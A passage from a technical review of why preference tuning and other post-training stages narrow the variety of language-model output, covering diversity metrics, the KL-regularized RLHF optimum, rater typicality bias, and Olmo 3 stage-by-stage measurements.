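| Collision ratio | 1 | 1.63 | 0.83 | 1 |

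The even split gets the best raw scores, and only the collision ratio shows that it is over-dispersed. None of the measures distinguishes the last column from the first, although a model with reversed shares writes mostly memoirs where people write mostly fantasy. A collision ratio of 1 means the output has the right amount of variety, but its mix of genres may still be wrong.

Skobelev and colleagues prove the converse, that a model that closely matches the human distribution must have nearly the right variety. The gap between the two collision probabilities can't exceed $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\text{human} \,\|\, \text{model})}$, where the divergence uses natural logarithms.

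They gave four small tuned models a description of a demographic group and a question from one of three large opinion surveys. They calculated the model's collision probability from its probabilities for the listed answers, and the human one from how often two different respondents in the group gave the same answer. The median ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one was between 1.61 and 2.92 for three of the models, so a typical group of respondents had roughly one and a half to three times the model's effective number of choices. For the fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, the median ratio was close to 1.

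On programming problems, the same four models had median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Qwen3.5-4B had collapsed on the surveys but was over-dispersed here, so a model can show too little variety on one task and too much on another. Some of its extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs had all passed their tests, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The paper mainly uses the ratio to track what happens when models are fine-tuned on human answers.

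MAUVE compares the texts themselves. As Kang and colleagues describe it, an embedding model encodes the human and model texts, and a clustering program sorts them all into bins. If $P$ is the human share in each bin and $Q$ the model's share, the method forms mixtures

$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1 - \lambda) Q$$

and measures how far $P$ and $Q$ each diverge from the mixture. A large $\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, R_\lambda)$ means that people write things the model doesn't. A large $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, R_\lambda)$ means that the model writes things people rarely do. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traces a curve that combines the two errors, and MAUVE is the area under it. A score near 1 means that the two samples are statistically indistinguishable.

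Noise and a narrow set of plausible texts both score poorly on MAUVE, and the reversed shares would also lower the score. But MAUVE can miss mode collapse because it pools texts from many prompts. A model could in principle give one fixed reply to each prompt and still cover the human range, if its replies to different prompts differed enough.

Kang and colleagues also compare the probability a model assigns to its own text with the probability it assigns to human text. If the two distributions match, the average surprise, $-\log p$, should be about equal for both. In the example, the tuned model's average surprise is 1.28 bits for its own choices of writer and 2.22 bits for the human choices, while a perfect base model's is 1.85 bits for both. But equal averages don't prove that the distributions match. The even split also has equal averages, exactly 2 bits each, because it gives every writer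 the same probability.

### Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the most prominent large study of sameness in model output, *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had sent to chatbots and tested models on a selection of them. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 answers to a prompt for a metaphor about time. Plotted in two dimensions, the 1,250 answers formed two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

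Across the wider set of requests, the average similarity between answers from the same model exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight models on average. Jiang and colleagues concluded that switching to another model, or combining several, does little to restore variety.

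Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence in September 2026. They collected 750 time metaphors from a newer set of 15 models and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 per cent. In 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rarer ones, and the second cluster was largely a product of the two-dimensional plot. In the newer data, such a plot preserved only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation.

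The corrected description still shows little variety, since one metaphor in nine out of ten answers is less varied than two equal clusters. The length of the tail also depends on which answers are counted. The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 across all the new answers, some of which offered the user several to choose from, and 1.9 among the answers that gave only one.

The more damaging criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to different requests as their baseline. Such pairs have a median similarity of only about 0.11, which almost any two answers to the same request would exceed, whoever wrote them. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's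 pairs exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so they were still more similar than the new baseline, but by much less than the first comparison suggested.

The stricter comparison still lacks a human reference, because all of its answers came from models, which may share a style. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human metaphors but dropped the pilot when they suspected that language models had written most of them. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so without a human sample nobody can say whether 90 per cent is too high a share for river metaphors. The result also depends on the topic, and time was among the least varied of the twelve topics in the study.

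In an October 2026 revision, Jiang and colleagues describe the clusters more cautiously, as two prominent regions of the projection, and acknowledge that random pairs are not a matched baseline. The basic similarity figure has held up in newer models, with Schaeffer and colleagues finding an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers. But Jiang and colleagues leave testing base models to future work, so their study can't show how much of the similarity comes from post-training.

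### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) has 1,100 prompts that invite varied replies, 1,000 from real ChatGPT users and 100 written for the benchmark. The researchers drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 tuned models at a temperature of 1. They also collected human answers to the 100 purpose-written prompts, but only from eight members of their own team.

The benchmark counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier compares each of a model's ten answers with the groups found so far, and an answer with no equivalent starts a new group. The number of groups is the "distinct" score, from 1 to 10.

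A second score, utility, adds quality. It models a user who has an 80 per cent chance of asking for another answer each time, and takes a weighted average over the ten answers:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i w_i n_i u_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = 0.8^{\,i-1}$$

Here $w_i$ is the chance that the user reaches answer $i$, so later answers count less. A reward model rates the answer's quality, $u_i$, from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 if it falls into an existing one.

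| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Larger models in a family were often less varied than smaller ones. The smallest Llama model had the most distinct answers of the 20 models but a lower utility than GPT-4o, which shows that a raw diversity score can favor a model with poorer answers. All the models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores may not describe current assistants.

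The eight researchers gave more varied answers than most of the models. Zhang and colleagues treat this variety as a rough lower bound for people in general, because all eight worked or studied at one institution. Asked for the best car to get in 2023, the researchers named eight different cars, while all five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid. For an imaginary roll of a 20-sided die, the five printed GPT-4o answers are between 13 and 17. The human answers range from 7 to 20, but six of the eight are 13 or higher, so a faithful simulation of these people would not be evenly spread either.

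The scores measure variety across independent answers to the same prompt. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, the three models they tested gave answers that were roughly as varied as those from humans. The models could therefore produce other answers, but rarely did so unless asked.

The classifier adds some uncertainty. The paper reports its accuracy on 100 held-out pairs as 79 per cent in the main text but 71 per cent in an appendix. The definition of "different" is a larger problem for simulating writers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately ignore differences of style, tone and length because they consider these of little use to someone looking for alternatives, so a schoolchild and a crime writer who told the same plot in their own voices would count as one answer.

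## Why does preference tuning narrow what a model writes?

If RLHF only maximized the reward model's score, the optimal language model would give the top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly and training tried every possible answer, because any probability on a second-best answer lowers the average score. Developers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model. How much variety is left depends on the balance between the score and the penalty, and an exact formula describes the result.

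### The ideal result of training

With the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a possible answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, and $r(x,y)$ is the answer's score. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model that training starts from. The divergence is the sum of $\pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over all answers. It is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. The developer chooses $\beta$, a positive number that sets how strongly training penalizes divergence.

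To find the best $\pi$, take the reference model's probabilities, multiply each by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divide by their total, $Z$, so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z$. When this replaces $r$ in the objective, the reference model cancels out and leaves

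$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. DPO has the same objective and therefore the same optimum.

Suppose raters give every fantasy story a score of 1, every schoolchild's story 0.8, every crime story 0.5 and every memoir 0. If the reference model has the human shares, the formula gives these results:

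| Kind of writer | Score | Reference model | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fantasy hobbyist | 1 | 40% | 50% | 90.5% |
| Schoolchild | 0.8 | 30% | 31% | 9.2% |
| Crime writer | 0.5 | 20% | 15% | 0.3% |
| Memoirist | 0 | 10% | 5% | 0.001% |
| Collision ratio | | 1 | 1.22 | 2.76 |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the model would write about one memoir in 97,000 stories. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum never gives zero probability to an answer that the reference model allows, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it rules out only total collapse. A researcher who sampled a thousand stories would almost certainly see no memoirs.

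GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the same formula to compare any two answers:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

A small difference in score can therefore become a very large difference in probability. They describe 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, if the reference model finds two answers equally likely, scoring 0.1 higher makes one of them more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other. Under these conditions, giving only one answer is the correct solution to the training problem.

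If two answers have the same score, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as another failure, because they want all good answers to be highly probable and the formula never promotes a good answer that was rare to begin with. For simulating writers, it would be ideal, because equal scores for all four kinds of story would preserve their shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent.

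Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference. The reference model is the prior, the score is evidence about which texts are wanted, and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. They argue that this explains why training with the penalty can keep a model fluent and varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty less favourably, as something that only counteracts the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning. Both descriptions fit the table, where $\beta = 1$ gives a mild update and $\beta = 0.1$ an extreme one. But an update that keeps the model fluent and varied can still be wrong for a simulation, because it shifts the model from what people write towards what they would write if they had to please the raters.

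### What happens to a named writer

The table assumes that all stories by one kind of writer get the same score. In practice, scores also differ between stories by the same writer, so the optimum changes both parts of the mixture formula: the writers' shares and the text each writer produces.

Suppose a fifth of crime writers' stories end happily, and raters score happy endings 0.3 higher. With $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of a happy ending by $e^3$, or about 20, so 83 per cent of the stories end happily even when the prompt asks for a crime writer. Naming the writer brings back the genre, but the endings still follow the raters' taste. In this way, preference tuning can cause steerability loss as well as default collapse, without any error in training.

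The reference model may already be narrow, too. The usual RLHF procedure uses the model after SFT as the reference, not the base model (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*). If SFT has removed most of the memoirs, the penalty makes it harder for preference tuning to restore them.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that even when two stories about a bear are equally harmless, raters favour the more familiar one. The paper calls this typicality bias and derives it from findings in psychology that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

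Zhang and colleagues use a base model's probabilities as a rough measure of familiarity. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt and later cancels out, they write the score as

$$r(x,y) = u(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $u(x,y)$ is the answer's real usefulness and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{u(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

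If all the answers are equally useful, only the second factor matters. With $\alpha/\beta = 2$, the optimum cubes each of the four shares and rescales them, so 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent become 64, 27, 8 and 1 per cent. These are the shares of the tuned model whose collision ratio was 1.63. The raters' slight preference for the familiar was enough to decide between equally useful answers, even though nobody involved in the training thought that fantasy was better than memoir.

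This calculation treats each kind of writer as a single answer, but the bias applies to individual texts. Suppose the hobbyists write ten different fantasy stories, each with a probability of 4 per cent, while the memoirists all write the same memoir, with a probability of 10 per cent. Cubing these probabilities makes memoirs more common than fantasy stories. So typicality bias can favour a smaller group of writers over a larger one if the smaller group's writing is more formulaic.

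To estimate the bias $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability was also rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 with the largest Llama 3.1 base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

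They also checked 2,500 pairs from each of several other preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in 54 to 62 per cent of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most of these datasets had no separate correctness ratings, so some of the difference may reflect better answers rather than more familiar ones. The HelpSteer estimate has a milder form of the same problem, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose is probably both more helpful and more predictable.

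A bigger difficulty is that the HelpSteer analysis estimated the bias using the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 300 tokens, a bias of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to only 0.0019 on the total. With $\beta = 0.1$, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7, but the converted value gives 1.02, which is almost no sharpening. At $\beta = 0.001$, the converted value would give 2.9, close to the example with the four writers. The data support a preference for familiar text, but they don't establish how much of the observed narrowing it causes.

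The random-number tests by West and Potts partly fit the theory. Tuning strengthened the base model's existing preference for 7, as sharpening would. But raising the temperature should reverse this kind of sharpening for a single-token answer, and in their tests it did not. Either the sharpening was too strong for the temperatures they tried, or something else had also changed.

In HelpSteer2, a successor to the first dataset, annotators often preferred one of two answers even when both had the same helpfulness score. According to *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), they did so consistently in 45.5 per cent of these cases. They may have favoured the more familiar answer, or they may have noticed a real difference in quality too small to show up on a five-point scale.

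### When the rater is another model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and a judge with a preference for predictable text could pass it on to the models it helps train. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found signs of this preference in judges that favour answers from their own model family. These judges assigned those answers about twice the probability per token as answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated favouritism by 61 per cent, although the study did not establish whether predictability caused it.

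If post-training also strengthened the taste for predictable text, each generation of judges would make the next generation of writers more predictable. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested for this in two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family. Tuning made the stories more predictable but hardly changed the judges' preferences. When asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, the study can't rule out growth of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

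The trained judges were also more swayed by a story's length and by the order in which the two stories appeared. When asked which text was "more creative", they could no longer reliably tell a story from the same words in random order, and one judge chose the scrambled version 87 per cent of the time. A developer who used such a judge to reward creativity might get more variety, but not of a useful kind.

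### One score for raters who disagree

Raters often disagree about which answer is better. Korbak and colleagues report that in two of OpenAI's main studies of human feedback, raters agreed with one another in 68 and 72 per cent of comparisons. The standard reward model reduces their judgements to one score per answer, using the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

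Here $d$ is the first answer's score minus the second's. Xiao and colleagues consider a case in which 51 per cent of raters prefer the first of two answers. The reward model can represent this split exactly, with $d = 0.04$. Without a penalty, the trained model would nevertheless give the first answer every time. With a penalty and a reference model that assigns both answers equal probability, the trained model favours the first answer more strongly as $\beta$ shrinks. The formula gives that answer a probability of 51 per cent at $\beta = 1$, 60 per cent at 0.1, and 98 per cent at 0.01.

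Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with a different distortion, which comes from the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal model's odds between two answers are the raters' odds multiplied by the reference model's odds. If raters are evenly split but the reference model's odds are 99 to 1 for one answer, the trained model's odds are also 99 to 1. They call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the model practically never gives the answer that a minority prefers. They prove that the distortion remains if the penalty uses another divergence of the same general family. Stopping the training early reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, because the training target is wrong.

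Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt from models based on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference models usually assigned one answer almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward models were much less one-sided. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the imbalance comes from length, since each extra token lowers the probability of a text. A long and a short story by the same writer can have very different probabilities, and the difference doesn't show how often the model writes as that person. The imbalance is therefore weaker evidence of lost opinions than it seems.

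Xiao and colleagues also have a different goal from someone simulating writers. They want the model's answers to match the raters' preferences, so they regard the reference model as the source of bias. In a simulation, the base model's shares are the best available estimate of who writes what, and the raters' scores are the source of bias. If training matched the scores in the table perfectly and ignored the reference shares, the four kinds of writer would get about 36, 29, 22 and 13 per cent. This mix is slightly over-dispersed, and it would reflect what readers like rather than what writers produce, which is what the simulation needs.

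A single score can also misrepresent the raters. According to Skobelev and colleagues, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan et al., 2023) shows that combining ratings from people who use different criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others.

Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank fantasy first, crime second and memoir last. Another 40 per cent rank them in the opposite order, and the remaining 20 per cent rank crime first, fantasy second and memoir last. If raters compare every pair equally often, crime wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, fantasy 50 per cent and memoir 40 per cent. Crime therefore gets the highest score, although only a fifth of the raters rank it first.

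Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these comparisons gives scores of about 0.27 for crime, 0 for fantasy and −0.27 for memoir. If the reference model wrote all three equally often, the optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ would be 93 per cent crime, 6 per cent fantasy and 0.4 per cent memoir. Crime, the compromise, dominates, and memoir almost disappears even though it is the favourite of 40 per cent of the raters. The same process may favour a moderate voice that few readers love or dislike.

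*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) makes a more general argument by proving a lower bound on the mismatch between a single reward function and a population with diverse preferences. This result and the Borda count both identify a loss in the reward model. The loss that Xiao and colleagues describe comes later and would occur even with a perfect reward model, so fixing one loss doesn't fix the other.

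### Where real training departs from the ideal

Typicality bias, preference collapse and the Borda count all narrow the target of training, so a better training algorithm would only reach that target more precisely. Skobelev and colleagues add that these effects persist however much preference data the developer collects.

Actual training can also miss its target. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, to choose randomly between 1 and 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. Since both answers had equal rewards, the ideal optimum would keep their original ratio. With ordinary training, all but one of the runs collapsed to a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already favoured, but not all did. The ideal ratio is the same for every run, so runs that settled on different numbers can't all have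 reached it.

The likely cause is how these algorithms learn from samples. While the model still makes many mistakes, if it produces one correct answer twice as often as another, training reinforces that answer about twice as often, so an early lead grows. A small penalty may be too weak to reverse this before training ends. The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* makes a related argument and proposes a different update rule, under which each action gets only a finite amount of reinforcement. Its analysis covers a simple table of actions rather than a language model.

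Another common explanation, which GX-Chen and colleagues dispute, is the direction of the divergence. Training minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which in Goodfellow's example makes a single bell curve settle on one of two peaks. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this happens because a bell curve has only one peak. A large language model can represent many, so if $\pi^*$ has several peaks, the model would reproduce all of them at the optimum.

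Real training may also narrow a model less than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real users' requests with a reward model and two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct answers out of ten went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, which is within the margin of error. Average semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19. Training usually stops well before the optimum, and this may matter more than the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from its starting point. The formula's extreme numbers therefore show the direction in which training pushes a model but don't predict how varied a finished assistant will be.

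### When narrowing is the purpose

Developers often want an assistant to give a narrow range of answers. Suppose a user asks whether a claim is true, and the model's evidence makes it 80 per cent likely. A model that imitated people might answer "yes" in eight runs out of ten and "no" in the other two. The user sees only one reply, which could be either. A good assistant says "probably" every time, so any single reply tells the user that the claim is likely but uncertain.

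Preference tuning may teach a less capable model to say "yes" every time, which removes the uncertainty from its answer as well as from its probabilities. Users who want to choose among several drafts need the drafts to differ. Korbak and colleagues accept that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may care only about the best output, but they argue for preserving the rest of the distribution because it can show how confident the model is and because the most probable output is often poor. Comparing many sampled translations or solutions can find a better one.

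The argument for "probably" doesn't apply to a simulated population, because differences between people are not uncertainty about one correct answer. If 80 per cent of a population would say "yes" and 20 per cent "no", a faithful simulation of a thousand people contains about 800 "yes" replies and 200 "no" replies. A thousand replies of "probably" would represent none of these people. Similarly, no single story can represent a hobbyist, a schoolchild, a crime writer and a memoirist at once. An assistant could describe the whole population in one reply, and the remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues uses this idea by asking a model for several answers with their probabilities.

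Standard preference tuning can't easily teach a model to produce the right mix of stories, because it scores one answer at a time. A rater who reads a memoir can't know whether it is the one story in ten that should be a memoir or the hundredth memoir in a row. The average score is a linear function of each kind of story's share of the output, so it is highest when the model writes only the best-scoring kind. If several kinds tie for the best score, every mix of them does equally well. Scores for individual stories therefore can't make 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent the uniquely best mix.

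With the penalty, equal scores would at least preserve a base model's original shares. But to get equal scores, raters would have to judge how convincingly a story represents its writer, and rate a schoolchild's clumsy homework as highly as a hobbyist's polished fantasy. Developers of assistants instead ask raters which answer is better. If they also choose $\beta$ by having people rate single answers, they won't detect the lost variety, because a rater would have to see several answers to the same prompt to notice it.

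## At which stage of training is variety lost, and is the data or the method to blame?

In theory, preference tuning narrows what a model writes, but most assistants go through SFT first, and many go through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks afterwards. To separate the effects of these stages, researchers need copies of the same model from before and after each one. The Allen Institute for AI publishes such copies of its Olmo models, along with the training data, so most of the evidence comes from Olmo models with about 7 billion parameters.

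### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the source of the story scores for Olmo 3 Think, compares 13 versions of Olmo 3. They are the base model, three successive stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six models from a third training route, RL-Zero. The researchers gave every version 15 tasks, including summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions on contested topics. They drew 16 answers to each prompt, usually with 500 prompts per task, and mainly measured the mean embedding distance between answers to the same prompt. For the Think models, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning.

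Think and Instruct both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order, but on different data. During SFT, Think learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct learned from about 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources that included three generations of GPT models. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

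The table shows how much of the base model's semantic diversity remained after each stage, in per cent.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, all 15 tasks | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Instruct, all 15 tasks | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| RL-Zero, all 15 tasks | – | – | 93 |
| Think, stories | 44 | 38 | 37 |
| Instruct, stories | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| RL-Zero, stories | – | – | 100 |
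| Think, contested topics | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Instruct, contested topics | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| RL-Zero, contested topics | – | – | 95 |

On average, Think lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT and another 4 per cent at DPO, while Instruct lost 38 and 23 per cent. The study attributes the difference to the data. Two teachers with similar training write similar answers, so a model that imitates them closely writes within the same narrow range.

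The comparison is complicated because Instruct's developers started from the Think model after SFT, which had already lost an average of 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT stage raised average diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base level, so its overall loss of 38 per cent is a large fall followed by a partial recovery. SFT can therefore also make a narrow model more varied. The recovery was small for stories, from 44 to 51 per cent, and on two of the 15 tasks the second round of SFT reduced variety further. These models don't show how much variety Instruct would have kept if it had started from the base model.

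The two lines also used different preference data. Instruct's included longer conversations and pairs that a GPT model had judged. DPO removed about a tenth of the diversity that remained in Think after SFT, and more than a third of what remained in Instruct. The study suggests that DPO removed little from Think because SFT had left little to remove, but this can't fully explain a difference in proportions. The study also proposes that after narrow SFT, the preferred and rejected answers both resemble what the model already writes, so DPO has little effect. Either this or the different preference data could explain the difference. For stories, the proportions were close, at 15 per cent for Think and 18 per cent for Instruct.

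The study reports only that the timing of the loss "co-varies" with the data, and leaves a direct test to future work. Such a test would train the same base model by the same method on answers from two teachers and, separately, on answers from many. For now, the similar final levels of the two lines, 38 and 34 per cent, suggest that broader data of this kind delays the loss more than it prevents it.

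Blaming either SFT or preference tuning may also be misleading, because the teacher models had already been tuned. A model that imitates them can inherit any narrowing caused by their preference tuning or reinforcement learning, as may have happened with text-davinci-002 in 2022. Some of the loss recorded at Olmo's SFT stage may therefore come from how another company trained its model. SFT on answers from many different people might have a quite different effect.

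RL-Zero's 93 per cent is the most encouraging figure in the study, but these models also changed less. They solved 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school maths problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. None of their training rewarded good stories, and a judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. The result shows that reinforcement learning on other tasks can leave a model's stories largely unchanged, but not what would happen if developers rewarded the stories. On the school maths problems, where a program could check the answers, a single stage of reinforcement learning cut Instruct's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's.

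### Better stories and fewer mistakes

The finished Think and Instruct models kept only 37 per cent of the base model's variety in stories, but their stories won more than 97 per cent of comparisons with the base model's. Most of this improvement also came with SFT, after which Think won 97 per cent of comparisons and Instruct 93 per cent.

The judge was a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, which compared two stories at a time and so could not penalize repetition across the whole set. The result is still an obstacle to keeping variety by leaving out SFT, because SFT made each story look much better even as it narrowed the range of stories. However, a higher win rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at simulating writers.

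Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. On tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured diversity among all of a model's answers and among the correct ones only. On the school maths problems, diversity fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think for all answers, and from 0.135 to 0.050 for correct ones. The second drop is about 70 per cent of the first, so about 70 per cent of the loss was real narrowing, meaning less variety among correct answers, and the rest came from removing errors. The study's own estimates for three maths tasks are a little lower, at 57 to 64 per cent. Real narrowing accounted for 83 per cent of the loss on instructions with strict format rules, but less than 10 per cent on one set of programming problems.

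Removing errors improves an assistant, but it makes a simulation of people less accurate, because people make mistakes. A simulated class of schoolchildren, for example, should get some sums wrong. Both parts of the loss of variety therefore matter in simulation. The method can't separate them for stories or opinions, which have no correct answers.

### Why earlier studies blamed preference tuning

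Before the Olmo 3 study, several papers had placed the main loss later in training. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to one prompt and across different prompts. Later papers cite *Attributing mode collapse in the fine-tuning of large language models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) for different conclusions. The Olmo 3 study cites it as attributing the loss in creative tasks to the reward step, while *The Price of Format* (Yun, An et al., 2025) cites it as evidence that SFT alone can reduce variety. The two conclusions are compatible, since both stages may contribute.

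The most direct conflict comes from *Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025), which tested two earlier generations of Olmo on stories. The models wrote 50 stories for each of 53 writing prompts from a Reddit forum. Each prompt also had 50 stories that people had written before language models were in wide use. SFT and DPO both reduced variety, but DPO had a much stronger effect on two measures, MAUVE and recall (the share of human stories that lie close to the model's stories in the embedding space). Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made little further difference.

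Olmo 3 Instruct also lost a large share of its diversity at DPO when averaged over 15 tasks, but not on stories, the only task that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested. There, it lost 49 per cent of the base model's diversity at SFT and only 9 per cent at DPO. The broader SFT data in the Instruct line therefore doesn't resolve the disagreement over stories.

The different measures may explain part of this. The Olmo 3 study measured how far apart a model's own stories were, whereas MAUVE and recall measure how well a model's stories match human ones. Suppose a model writes almost nothing but fantasy after SFT, in prose that still resembles the hobbyists', and DPO then gives every story the same polished style. The distance between the model's stories might hardly change at DPO because they were already similar, but recall would drop sharply because few human stories would still have a close match.

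The prompts also differed. Peeperkorn and colleagues began each of the 50 stories with the first 20 tokens of a different human story, so that base models would write stories at all. A tuned model that would otherwise have used the same opening every time was therefore given 50 different ones. If SFT mainly causes default collapse, these openings would hide much of the variety lost at that stage. The loss at DPO would then be more serious for simulation, because it appeared even though each prompt contained a sample of the writer's own prose.

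They also sampled at a temperature of 1, while the Olmo 3 study used 0.6. The lower temperature may make an early loss look more complete and leave less variety for later stages to remove. Finally, the three generations of Olmo had different training data. Running both sets of measurements on the same Olmo 3 checkpoints would show which of these differences matters, and the models needed are public.

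### Elias and the lighthouse

Stage-by-stage scores show when variety falls, but not why a model settles on one story rather than another. To investigate this, *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) traced one set of repeated details back to the training data. Hamilton and Mimno gave five short requests, such as "Write a story" and "Please tell a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and Olmo 3 Think. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, producing 20,000 stories in total.

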